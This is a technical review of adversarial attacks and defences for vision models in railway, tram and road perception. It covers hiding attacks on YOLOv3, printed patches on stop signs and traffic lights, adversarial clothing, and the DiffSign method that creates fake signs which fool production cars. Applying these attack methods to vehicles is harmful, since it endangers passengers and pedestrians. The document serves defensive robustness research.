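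"Track detection" in the defence study's title refers to finding defects, and the phrase may have the same meaning in the vulnerability study's title. An inspection camera can view the rails from close up, and staff can check its findings later. A train that uses a camera to identify its own track must do so immediately and from far away. High scores for finding defects would therefore be weak evidence of how well a system can identify the track a train is on.

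### Cars and buses in front of a tram

In *Adversarial Example Generation Method for Vehicle Environment Perception System*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked the YOLOv3 detector with 1,094 pictures from a tram line in Shenzhen. Trams often share streets with cars and have much shorter stopping distances than main-line trains, so these results fall between railway and road evidence.

Their hiding attack adds up the detector's confidence in all the objects it has found and changes the picture to lower that sum:

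xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ Σᵢ Cᵢ(xₜ))

Here Cᵢ is the confidence for object i, and the step size α is 0.02. This white-box attack uses a formula similar to BIM's but with the sign reversed, because it lowers a confidence instead of raising a loss. In the published example, an L∞ change of 0.05 made YOLOv3 miss the objects. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 13/255, which is larger than the 4/255 or 8/255 common in defence research.

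A second attack made YOLOv3 label cars as buses. The researchers tested it on the 115 tram pictures that contained those classes. This error matters less than missing a vehicle, since a tram has to stop for either on its track.

Huang and colleagues report that both attacks also worked on 404 pictures of German streets from the Cityscapes dataset. They found their method more effective than two attacks adapted from image classification, though they give the mAP results only as plots. Under the L∞ limit, their altered pictures were less similar to the originals than those from the other methods, so some of the advantage may come from a more visible change.

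The same paper cites a 2020 tram study in which improved versions of two gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, fooled Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues tested no defence in 2022. Winter and colleagues adversarially trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, with large gains against fixed attack pictures. Repeating that training on tram images, then recomputing the attacks, would directly test whether the gains carry over to rail.

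### Generative adversarial networks in railway research

Some railway papers use "adversarial" or "adversarial training" to refer to a different method, the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce realistic pictures while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The method does not search for small changes to a picture that would mislead a trained recognition model.

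Guo, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *High-Speed Railway Intruding Object Image Generating with Generative Adversarial Networks*, generated images of objects intruding on the line because real examples from operating railways are scarce. Such images can be used to train a detector on more kinds of objects and scenes, but the detector still needs a separate test against attacks.

Another use is to compare a picture with what the track should look like. *Intelligent Railway Foreign Object Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used two cameras mounted under a train. An encoder network compresses each colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels from 49,152 values to 512, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from those 512. Both learn only from pictures of track without foreign objects, so when an object appears, the decoder should rebuild the track without it. The difference between the original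 and rebuilt pictures then shows where the object is.

Wang and colleagues train the encoder and decoder to reduce the differences between the original and rebuilt pictures, both in pixel values and in the encoder's internal features. A discriminator also learns to tell real pictures from rebuilt ones, to make the rebuilt track look more realistic. Like Brucker and colleagues' method, this one needs no list of possible obstacles. Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms several established methods.

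An attacker would try to make the rebuilt picture match the input even though an object is present. The described training does not include such an attack. Better detection of ordinary foreign objects is useful, but it is little evidence of robustness to a calculated perturbation.

In *Adversarial Reconstruction Based on Tighter Oriented Localization for Catenary Insulator Defect Detection*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues use a reconstruction method to detect defects in the insulators that separate the overhead wire from its supports. Counting papers like this one as adversarial defences would make the railway evidence look much larger than it is.

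### Signals and other gaps

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and web searches in English and Chinese found no study of attacks or defences for railway signals. This gap is serious for trains that use cameras to read lineside signals, because mistaking a red signal for a green one could let a train into an occupied section of track. Studies of road traffic lights can suggest methods, but railway signals differ in shape, position and viewing distance.

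The searches did not cover German-language work, level crossings, or the German projects KI-LOK and safe.trAIn, which deal with the testing and safety of AI in trains, so they may have missed relevant experiments.

Two other papers have links to railways but are not clear evidence of how a defence performs on railway images. The KTH Railway Group in Stockholm partly funded *SpaNN* (2025), a method for detecting several adversarial patches in one picture. In *Research on adversarial attacks and defense performance of image classification models*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) list urban rail among the uses of the classifiers they study.

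A common adversarial test would make results easier to compare, but RAIL-BENCH, by Bätz and colleagues, does not include one. Its five challenges are the three tasks described earlier plus tracking several objects over time and estimating the train's motion from a single camera.

*Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) considers natural perturbations a more practical concern than adversarial attacks because a model is unlikely to encounter adversarial inputs in reality. This is a persuasive reason to give low priority to attacks that change every pixel, since they require access to the train's image data, but it is less persuasive for printed patches. How often patches appear depends on whether someone wants to disrupt a train, which past images from the line cannot show.

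The table lists the evidence from images of railways and trams. It leaves out the GAN studies and retraining on natural disturbances.

| Recognition task | Attack and budget | Defence | New attack on the defended model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, light and tunnels (Hou and colleagues) | BIM, budget not given in the abstract | Adversarial training | Not stated in the abstract |
| Weather, light and tunnels (Gao and colleagues) | DeepTRE, up to 50,000 pixels | Unclear whether the model was the retrained one | Unclear |
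| Track defects (Cui and colleagues) | Not given in the abstract | Adversarial training with denoising; distillation with adversarial examples | Not stated in the abstract |
| Track detection, possibly defects (Cui and colleagues) | StrRS or DAG-NES with simulated weather, budget not given in the abstract | None reported | Not applicable |
| Vehicles in front of a tram (Huang and colleagues) | White-box hiding and mislabelling, L∞ 0.05 in the published examples | None | Not applicable |
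| Signals and their aspects | No study found | No study found | No study found |
| Level crossings | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

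## Measured results on road signs, traffic lights and pedestrians

The closest available evidence on railway signals comes from road research, where several teams have trained models to resist printed patterns. None of the results below come from railway images.

### Training against a printed pattern

When the threat is a printed patch instead of a small change to every pixel, the min-max objective becomes

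min_θ E [ max_{m, p} L(θ, (1 − m) · x + m · p, y) ]

Here the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch's content. A limit on the patch's area replaces the budget ε. The inner step has to choose both the patch's position and its content. Gradients work well for choosing the content but poorly for choosing the position, because moving a patch replaces whole blocks of pixels at once.

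Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, therefore made the two choices separately. For each training picture, they did the following:

1. Slide a grey rectangle across the picture and record the loss at each position.
2. Fix the rectangle where the loss is highest.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle only.
4. Train on the result with the correct label.

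For a picture 32 pixels wide, trying the grey rectangle at every second pixel takes up to 256 passes through the network. A faster version computes the gradient once, adds up its squared values inside each possible rectangle, and tries only the ten positions with the highest totals.

The test used 16 types of US road sign and an earlier attack that puts several small stickers at fixed places on a stop sign. The training rectangle was a single square covering about 5% of the picture, so the training and test attacks differed in shape. The table also includes randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer.

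| Defence | All signs, unaltered | Stop signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 100% | 25% |
| Whole-image adversarial training, up to 16/255 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Rectangle training, faster search | 95.8% | 100% | 84% |

The test used only 40 stop signs, and the stickers were digital. The table shows each method at its best settings. Across 16 combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of PGD steps, accuracy with stickers ranged from 71% to 90.5%. Choosing the best combination on the same 40 signs inflates the result, but even the worst combination was 46 percentage points above the undefended model.

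Rectangle training also helped against patches larger than those used in training. When a patch covered 10% of the picture, accuracy on the wider set of signs was 88.4%, compared with 58.6% for the undefended model. When it covered 25%, accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 22.5% for the undefended model.

Rectangle training was much weaker against whole-image attacks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 46.9% with rectangle training, 24.7% with no defence and 86.8% with whole-image adversarial training. At 16/255, rectangle training was almost useless, with 6.7% accuracy. A developer worried about both kinds of attack would have to train on both.

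### One pattern for every picture

The training above computes a new patch for each picture. A poster beside the road cannot change as a car approaches or as a traffic light turns from red to green, so a real attacker needs a universal patch, meaning one pattern that works in most pictures. The maximum then moves outside the average:

min_θ max_p E [ L(θ, x with patch p, y) ]

This attacker is weaker but takes more computation to simulate, because each candidate patch has to be tested on many pictures and the best patch changes whenever the model's weights change.

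In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) of Bosch reduced the computation needed by keeping a set of patches and improving them throughout training. They used ten patches for traffic lights. At each training step, the computer picks one stored patch, adjusts it with three gradient steps to mislead the current model, and trains the model on the patched picture. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the adjusted one, so a pixel stored as 100 and adjusted to 120 becomes 105. Each stored patch keeps its own target class and step size, which stops them all from exploiting the same weakness.

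A YOLOv3 detector was tested on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset with a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, which covered 0.45% of a 1,280 × 704 picture. The patches used in training never overlapped a traffic light. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| One patch, updated once per batch | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
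| Ten patches, starting from random noise | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Ten patches, starting from pieces of real pictures | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The ordinary detector's mAP fell much further than its recall, so the patch harmed detection mainly by making the detector report traffic lights that weren't there. Training with ten patches prevented nearly all of this without lowering mAP on clean images. One plausible reason is that the patch left the traffic light intact, so the detector could learn to ignore the patch without losing useful information about the light.

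This is stronger evidence than most in this field because Metzen and colleagues ran new attacks on each trained detector, with 4,000 steps and many different settings. The detector trained with one patch kept an mAP of 0.40 when the attack started from random noise, but only 0.26 when the attack used smooth, coarse patterns. Testing with the noise attack alone would have made that detector look almost perfectly robust.

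The experiment was digital, however, and it accepted any box with an IoU above 0.1, a very lenient threshold. The detector also missed more than half of the lights without any attack. In a companion experiment on everyday pictures, adversarial training took about two days on one graphics card, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training.

### The AdROD comparison

The most useful recent comparison is in *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They adversarially trained one YOLO detector on patched stop signs and another on patched people. They compared these with their own defence, AdROD, and with five defences that filter, compress or mask the picture. The table includes two of these five. LGS smooths areas with sharp brightness changes, and SAC looks for patches and removes them.

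The table gives attack success rates on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly.

| Target and attack | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | LGS | SAC | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 0.701 | 0.153 | 0.490 | 0.701 | 0.180 |
| Stop sign, FTE | 0.851 | 0.187 | 0.644 | 0.851 | 0.218 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 0.728 | 0.190 | 0.521 | 0.728 | 0.195 |
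| Stop sign, SysAdv with a smooth pattern | 0.375 | 0.093 | 0.414 | 0.375 | 0.153 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.172 |
| Person, square patch | 0.587 | 0.646 | 0.298 | 0.124 | 0.088 |
| Traffic light, flush patch | 0.443 | 0.234 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.096 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 0.729 | 0.483 | 0.351 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Car, fixed position | 0.913 | 0.614 | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.247 |
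| Car, free position | 0.868 | 0.504 | 0.667 | 0.534 | 0.288 |

On stop signs, adversarial training gave the lowest success rate for all four attacks. For people, the success rate of rectangular patches barely changed, and that of square patches rose from 0.587 to 0.646. For traffic lights and cars, adversarial training prevented about a third to a half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The source of the images may also explain some of these differences, since the pictures of people came from COCO, while the team recorded the traffic lights and cars themselves.

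Training on stop signs lowered clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 0.562 to 0.539. AdROD's score was almost the same, at 0.541. The 2.3-point drop from stop-sign training is small compared with the 20 points or more that Faster R-CNN lost in whole-image training on everyday photographs, although the detectors and data differ.

Wu, Guo and colleagues compared their own method with adversarially trained detectors, each trained on only one kind of object. A fairer comparison would have included a detector trained on patched signs, people, traffic lights and cars together.

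The attacks were also a lenient test of the trained detector, because the patches in the table were optimised against the undefended model, much like the fixed test pictures in the CEA List benchmark. An attacker who had the trained detector's weights could probably do better than 0.093 to 0.190 on stop signs. The poor result for people is more reliable, because the patches worked even though they were not optimised against the trained detector.

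### A printed patch on a real stop sign

Wu, Guo and colleagues also printed the SysAdv patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, where the camera could not capture the pattern well enough. The attack's success rate was 0.78 between 12 and 8 metres, 1.00 between 8 and 4 metres, and 0.46 between 4 metres and 1 metre. The patch's designers had optimised it for few views from within 4 metres.

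AdROD cut the attack's average success rate over the approach to 0.025. The detector trained on patched stop signs performed about as well, but the one trained on patched people did much worse. This supports the finding from the digital tests that training has to include the kind of object being attacked.

A car at 40 km/h that slows at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop, so it could detect this sign before the patch took effect. Whether it stops depends on how the software treats a sign it has detected and then lost. In the team's driving simulation, the car braked only after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time. With the undefended detector, the car missed more stops at higher speeds. With AdROD running continuously, it missed none at speeds up to 40 km/h. The simulation did not include the adversarially trained detectors.

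A third party recorded another test from a vehicle driving at 20 km/h. AdROD reduced the patch's success rate from 0.759 to 0.310 for one version and from 0.719 to 0.219 for another. Both reduced rates are still far higher than the 0.025 measured on the team's own road. The samples were probably small, since the published rates match fractions of 29 and 32 frames, or about three seconds of video each.

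The team also tried semi-transparent patterns that cover the whole stop sign. Up to an opacity of 0.3, AdROD did better than every other defence, including the detector trained on stop signs with solid patches. At higher opacities the pattern distorted the sign so much that every detector performed worse. Adversarial training on stop signs therefore gave weaker protection when the type of pattern changed.

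### How AdROD works and what it costs

AdROD trains only on clean pictures and relies on randomness. For each video frame, a HyperNetwork (a network that produces weights for another network) turns random numbers into ten sets of small changes to an ordinary detector's weights, producing ten slightly different detectors.

Producing every weight directly would take far too much memory. The HyperNetwork instead produces two thin matrices, B and A, for each layer it changes:

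Θ′ = Θ + BA

For a layer with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, rank-4 matrices contain only 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers. The random numbers also determine how the software shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block before a detector processes the picture. A patch designed for one detector may still fool some of the ten detectors but seldom fools them all. AdROD treats strong disagreement among them as a sign of a hidden object.

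The defence needs both kinds of randomness. In one test with SysAdv, the attack success rate was 0.613 with random weights alone, 0.498 with shuffling alone and 0.195 with both. The combination lowered clean mAP to 0.424, and AdROD recovered most of the loss by merging the results with those of the ordinary detector.

Running ten detectors cut the rate from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4 on an embedded computer that could fit in a vehicle. A second version of AdROD runs only the ordinary detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears and stays missing for three frames, then starts the extra detectors. It averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. Its success rate in the outdoor test was 0.058, but the extra detectors may never start if a patch hides an object from the moment it comes into view. Adversarial training does not slow detection in this way.

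The team then tested AdROD against an attacker who knew everything about it except the random numbers it would draw. The attacker generated sample detectors and optimised one patch against all of them. The success rate on stop signs rose from 0.195 to at most 0.257. A second attack, which also tried to make the sample detectors agree with each other, did no better.

These results are encouraging, but the attack may have been too weak. When the attacker optimised a patch against ten sample detectors instead of two, its success rate against even the undefended detector was only 0.222 to 0.326, compared with 0.728 for the original patch. The search evidently found poor patches, and a better search might find ones that work better against AdROD. The study never tested the adversarially trained detectors against an adaptive attack, so it does not show which defence would resist one better.

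### Patches on every object

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors with patches on many kinds of object. They were particularly concerned with clothing covered in a misleading pattern, which covers far more of a person than a patch does.

The method puts a square patch at a random position inside the box around each object in a training picture. If the patch were always in the same place, the detector could learn to use it to find the box. The method divides the patch into smaller squares and keeps the half of them with the largest gradients, where a change is likely to do the most harm. It also changes every pixel in the picture by up to 4/255.

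Training on patches alone gave poor protection against patterned clothing. Doubling the patch size, the obvious remedy, sharply reduced robustness. The researchers suspect that a large patch hides too much of the object for the detector to learn anything from the rest. The small whole-image change covers the entire person but leaves the person recognisable.

A Faster R-CNN trained this way detected people with an AP of 60.2% against the clothing attack AdvTexture and 56.4% against another, AdvCaT. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that the AdvTexture result is a 29.7% improvement on the best earlier defence. They started from a robust backbone and used "free" training, which took about as much computation as ordinary training. Unlike the AdROD comparison, their tests used adaptive attacks.

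The two studies used different detectors, attacks and scores, so they don't show which defence is better. But PBCAT's results make it harder to generalise from AdROD's results on people. AdROD's training on stop signs did not protect the detection of people, while PBCAT's training with patches on people and other objects protected it against patterns that were not in the training.

Real clothing is a harder test for an attack than a pattern pasted into a picture, because cloth folds and people move. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes how to print a repeating pattern on cloth and tailor it into an outfit, and reports that one such outfit defeated several defences in the physical world.

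### Training on hidden parts of a sign

A different approach is to prove that no patch of a given size can change a classifier's answer. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies an existing method, PatchCleanser, to German road signs. PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with black squares and compares the classifier's answers.

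The main test used pictures of 128 × 128 pixels and patches of 20 × 20, or 2.4% of the area. A grid of 36 overlapping masks ensures that at least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it is. There are 666 ways to apply one or two of these masks. If the classifier gives the right answer for all 666 on the clean picture, the method can guarantee the right answer on any patched version. When a mask covers the patch, the classifier gives the right answer, and adding any second mask doesn't change it. The classifier may give a wrong answer if a mask leaves the patch visible, but adding the covering mask changes the answer to the right one, which exposes the error.

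With an ordinary classifier, this guarantee held for 4.8% of the test pictures. A mask over the centre of a sign can hide the digits, making a 30 km/h sign look the same as an 80 km/h one. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifier on pictures covered by random pairs of these masks, with extra weight on the centre. The share of pictures for which the guarantee held rose to 60.0%.

The masks are random rather than chosen to do the most harm, so this is not adversarial training. However, its guaranteed result holds against any patch of that size. The retrained system also classified 85.7% of patched pictures correctly, compared with 76.6% for a classifier with no defence. The 85.7% figure is less reliable than the guarantee because the patches were designed to fool the undefended classifier. The test used 2,000 pictures with digital patches. The defence can need up to 666 passes through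 the network for one picture.

Simpler training methods do not seem to be a good substitute for adversarial training. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), general-purpose methods such as label smoothing, which teaches a classifier to be less certain, usually made sign classifiers less robust. Compressing the image raised accuracy under a sticker attack by 8.7 points for one network but reduced it under shadow attacks. The study's own method, which guides the sign classifier with a model trained on images and text, improved accuracy under every attack tested.

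### What this suggests for railway signals

The road results give railway developers good reason to train on patches placed on or near signals, and to train separately for people on the track. In the AdROD comparison, adversarial training on stop signs gave only partial protection for traffic lights and none for people. Training a detector on road signs, or even on railway signals, may not protect its recognition of other objects in front of a train.

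The road studies provide much less evidence on reading a signal's aspect. COCO has a single class for traffic lights, so a detector trained on it finds a light without reporting its colour. AdROD's rates for traffic lights therefore don't include red lights read as green. The Bosch detector has four classes, but its mAP combines all kinds of error. Neither study reports how often an attack causes a stop signal to be read as a proceed signal, which is the rate that matters most on a railway.

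Traffic lights are also harder to attack with stickers than road signs. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) points out that an attacker cannot feasibly cover a traffic light or put stickers on its important parts, and that one patch has to work while the light changes. Both points should apply to railway signals, so the Bosch design, with a patch near the light, is a better model for railway tests than stickers on a stop sign.

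A patch closer to the train can be smaller, but a moving train passes it sooner. With the illustrative camera from the braking example, a board beside a signal 300 metres away would have to be 3.8 metres wide to span the 64 pixels of the Bosch patch. At 50 metres from the train, the board would need to be only 64 centimetres wide, and it could appear in the same picture as the distant signal. A train at 160 km/h would pass it about a second later, so the attack would have little time to work. It would have much longer if the train were waiting at a red signal or moving slowly through a depot.

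Masking is less promising for signals than for signs. A mask over the centre of a sign may leave part of a digit visible, but if a signal displays its aspect with one lit lamp, a mask over that lamp may leave nothing useful, and training cannot recover information that is missing from the picture. A guarantee would require either assuming that the attacker cannot cover the lamp or using another source, such as a second camera view.

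AdROD's low frame rate of 5.4 frames per second might matter less on a train. At 160 km/h, a train travels about 8 metres between frames, which is small compared with its braking distance of about 1,410 metres. However, the AdROD tests used 640 × 640 pixel images, and detecting a distant signal may require much larger ones, which would slow the system further.

The Bosch experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with images from FRSign or GERALD, which are datasets of French and German railway signals. Researchers would need to generate new attacks against the trained detector and count red signals classified as green separately from missed signals and false detections.

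## Attacks that were not in the training

The training objective covers every attack within a stated set of changes, such as changes of at most 4/255 per input value. It does not limit the loss for attacks outside that set.

### How far outside the set a patch lies

The colour picture in the earlier example has 150,528 input values, each between 0 and 1. If an attack moves every value by the full budget of 4/255, or about 0.0157, the total Euclidean (L2) change is 0.0157 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1, which is the largest L2 change the budget allows.

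If a patch covers 1% of the values and changes each of those 1,505 values by 0.5, each change is about 32 times the per-value limit, and the L2 size is 0.5 × √1,505 ≈ 19.4. The table also includes a shadow that darkens half the picture by 0.3.

| Illustrative change | Share of values changed | Change to each of them | L2 size | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image attack at 4/255 | 100% | 0.016 | 6.1 | about 2,360 |
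| Patch | 1% | 0.5 | 19.4 | about 750 |
| Shadow | 50% | 0.3 | 82 | about 22,600 |

The patch lies far outside the set of image changes used in training, even though it leaves 99% of the picture untouched and its changes add up to less than a third of those in the whole-image attack.

Training against small changes can even favour a model that is weak against patches. For example, the linear score from earlier could have two versions. One has a weight of 0.001 on every input in the picture, while the other has a weight of 0.02 on 1,505 inputs in one small area and zero on the rest.

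| Model | Drop in score, 4/255 everywhere | Drop in score, worst patch on 1% of values |
|---|---|---|
| Spread weights | 2.36 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated weights | 0.47 | 15 |

If both models do equally well on clean pictures, adversarial training at 4/255 prefers the concentrated one, which a single well-placed patch can defeat.

Deep networks trained on L∞ attacks have a similar weakness, even though they are not linear. *Auto-ART* tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard under several norms. Attacks limited by the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, were consistently the most harmful. This limit allows large changes to a few values. Robust accuracy was 12.3 points below the L∞ score when averaged over the norms, and 23.5 points below it under each model's worst norm.

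### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. Developers can minimise the loss under the worst of them:

min_θ E [ maxₖ max_{δ ∈ Sₖ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

or the average over all of them:

min_θ E [ (1/K) Σₖ max_{δ ∈ Sₖ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here Sₖ is the set of changes that attack type k allows, and K is the number of types. Suppose a whole-image attack raises the loss on a picture to 0.4 and a patch raises it to 1.6. Worst-case training uses only the patched picture, while average training uses both, with a mean loss of 1.0. Worst-case training suits an attacker who picks the most effective method, but one strong attack type can dominate the training. Average training can leave the model poorly defended against one type if it does well against the others.

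Test scores for several attacks are combined in the same two ways. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack type, so it cannot exceed the lowest single score, as *S2O* (2026) points out. If a model classifies 60 of 100 pictures correctly under one attack and 60 under another, it may classify as few as 20 correctly under both. *Generalist++* (2025) instead uses "union" for the average of two scores. With scores of 70% and 30%, that average is 50%, but the true union accuracy is at most 30%.

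Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained on 21 attack types. Three use the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, and the other 18 include adversarial versions of fog, snow, blur and image compression. Their method, CAS, uses one type per training step and favours types that have recently reduced the loss, both on pictures attacked with that type and on pictures attacked with other types. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, the small photographs used in earlier sections. Each method started from the same L∞-trained network, and the times are averages over three datasets.

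| Further training | Clean | Mean of 3 norm attacks | Mean of 18 other attacks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% | – |
| One random type per step | 84.6% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 40 minutes |
| Average of all 21 types | 84.6% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 13 hours |
| CAS | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 40 minutes |

All three methods raised accuracy under attack by 13 to 23 points without lowering clean accuracy. Computing every attack at every step took about 20 times as long as choosing one at random and was hardly any better. However, the test attacks were of the same 21 types as the training attacks, so these scores are weak evidence of robustness to other types.

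Training on one attack type can also undo protection against another. For each of many attack types, Wang and colleagues trained an L∞-trained network for three more epochs on that type alone, then measured its accuracy under the others. Training on norm attacks helped against most other types, but training on most other types reduced robustness to norm attacks. The losses outweighed the gains when summed over all pairs. CAS reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. As the researchers added more types, the overall average rose while accuracy under norm attacks slowly fell. A railway developer who adds shadows and patches to the training should therefore measure robustness to each type separately.

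New attacks may also appear after training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) covers how to update an already robust model when this happens, since most defenses against multiple attacks assume that the developer knows every attack in advance.

### Benchmarks built from unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that uses attacks developers agree not to train on. The attacks are pixel changes limited by their total size (L1), warping, changes to compressed image data, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. The computer adjusts the fog's shape, or the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, to mislead the model. Light snow adjusted this way did more harm than heavy random snow.

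A score of 100 means that a model does as well against an attack as a model trained directly on that attack. The budgets in this table use the 255-step brightness scale. The L2 budget of 2,400 allows a change of about 6 steps per value if the change is spread evenly.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Mean score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
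| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ 16 and L2 4,800 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Some protection carries over to new attacks. L2 training raised the mean score against them from 14.0 to 50.7, with fog as the main exception. Raising the L∞ budget from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points, but it lowered the score on unforeseen attacks and reduced clean accuracy by nine points, so a team that tuned its model on the L∞ score alone would choose the wrong budget. Training on the worse of two attacks took twice the computation of L2 training and added 0.2 points.

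Ordinary augmentation, which varies the training pictures without attacking the model, also helped a little. One such method, AugMix, raised the mean score of an otherwise ordinary network from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training achieved far more, but AugMix had almost no drawbacks.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 with nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They also compared each model with one trained directly on the attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. If the specialised model got 60% of pictures right under some attack, a model scoring 3.30 would get about 2% right, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

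The worst-case score depends on a single attack at a single strength, so a benchmark with milder attacks would produce higher scores. Extra training images raised the average score but left the worst case about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case. Larger networks generally did no better than smaller ones. Attacks that move pixels slightly sideways were the hardest to resist, and no model in the comparison scored above 38.48 on the warping attack.

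Dai and colleagues also distinguish developers who know some of the attacks they will face from those who know none, such as a developer who prepares for invisible changes and then faces a patch attack. A developer who installs a standard L∞-trained network in a train is in the same position. In the road results, training a detector on patched stop signs likewise did not protect its detection of people.

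### Shadows and light

A shadow or reflection can cover half a sign, so it is neither small nor confined to a patch. People barely notice it because they see shadows on signs every day. Ji and colleagues list attacks with lasers, neon light, reflected light and projectors, which work from a distance and leave no trace.

Software computes a shadow attack by placing a dark polygon over the sign and searching for the corner positions that most mislead a classifier across a range of simulated views. A developer could run the same search inside adversarial training, adjusting the polygon's corners instead of individual pixel values. It is not known whether this would also protect against reflections.

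LAMDA, published in August 2026 in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, takes another route and uses no adversarial examples at all. Before training, a vision-language model (one trained on both images and text) describes each class of sign, for instance as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder turns these descriptions and the class names into fixed lists of numbers. The classifier then trains with three losses:

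L = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. L_align is low when the network's internal features for a picture match the description of the correct sign. L_proto is low when the classifier's outputs reflect how similar the class names are, so that two speed limits count as closer than a speed limit and a stop sign. λ and μ are both 1 in the main tests. The text models are needed only in training, so the finished classifier runs at its normal speed.

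Each cell in the table gives accuracy without LAMDA, then with it.

| Signs and network | Clean | Light | Shadow | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, ResNet-18 | 96.0 / 100.0 | 75.8 / 79.4 | 61.4 / 73.9 | 50.4 / 54.8 |
| German, Swin-T | 99.5 / 100.0 | 75.6 / 76.6 | 71.1 / 74.4 | 66.9 / 69.1 |
| US, ResNet-34 | 98.6 / 99.4 | 42.3 / 55.5 | 58.4 / 64.8 | 56.8 / 64.6 |
| US, ViT-B/16 | 98.9 / 99.8 | 43.3 / 44.7 | 60.2 / 70.3 | 43.6 / 46.5 |

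The improvement depends on the content of the descriptions. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text, shadow accuracy for the German ResNet-18 fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. In a small outdoor test with a patched speed-limit sign, four networks, each tested at four distances, gave the right answer in 12 of 16 cases with LAMDA and 6 of 16 without it.

These gains do not show that LAMDA is better than adversarial training, which was left out of the comparison with nine other defences because every method had to train on clean pictures only. The researchers also computed all the attacks on two fixed networks, never on the defended ones, and left adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker with the classifier's weights would probably do more harm. In addition, all four networks reached 99.99% clean accuracy on German signs, from starting points between 96.0% and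 99.5%, and such a uniform result needs independent confirmation.

To rank the two approaches, researchers would have to train the same networks with each, then compute new shadow, light and patch attacks against every trained model.

### Signs that only the computer sees

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to design pictures that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but most people would take for a logo or graffiti. An attacker could print one on a poster, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. A limit on pixel changes means little here because there is no original sign to compare the picture with.

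The method, DiffSign, fooled detectors in 83.3% of physical tests, which varied the distance, angle, light and type of sign. It also worked on two commercial sign-recognition systems in production cars, whose internals the team did not know. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing on an average of 97% of passes. In a simulation, the car stopped unnecessarily in all ten trials with DiffSign and in none with earlier attacks, which worked only at short range, too late to affect the driving software.

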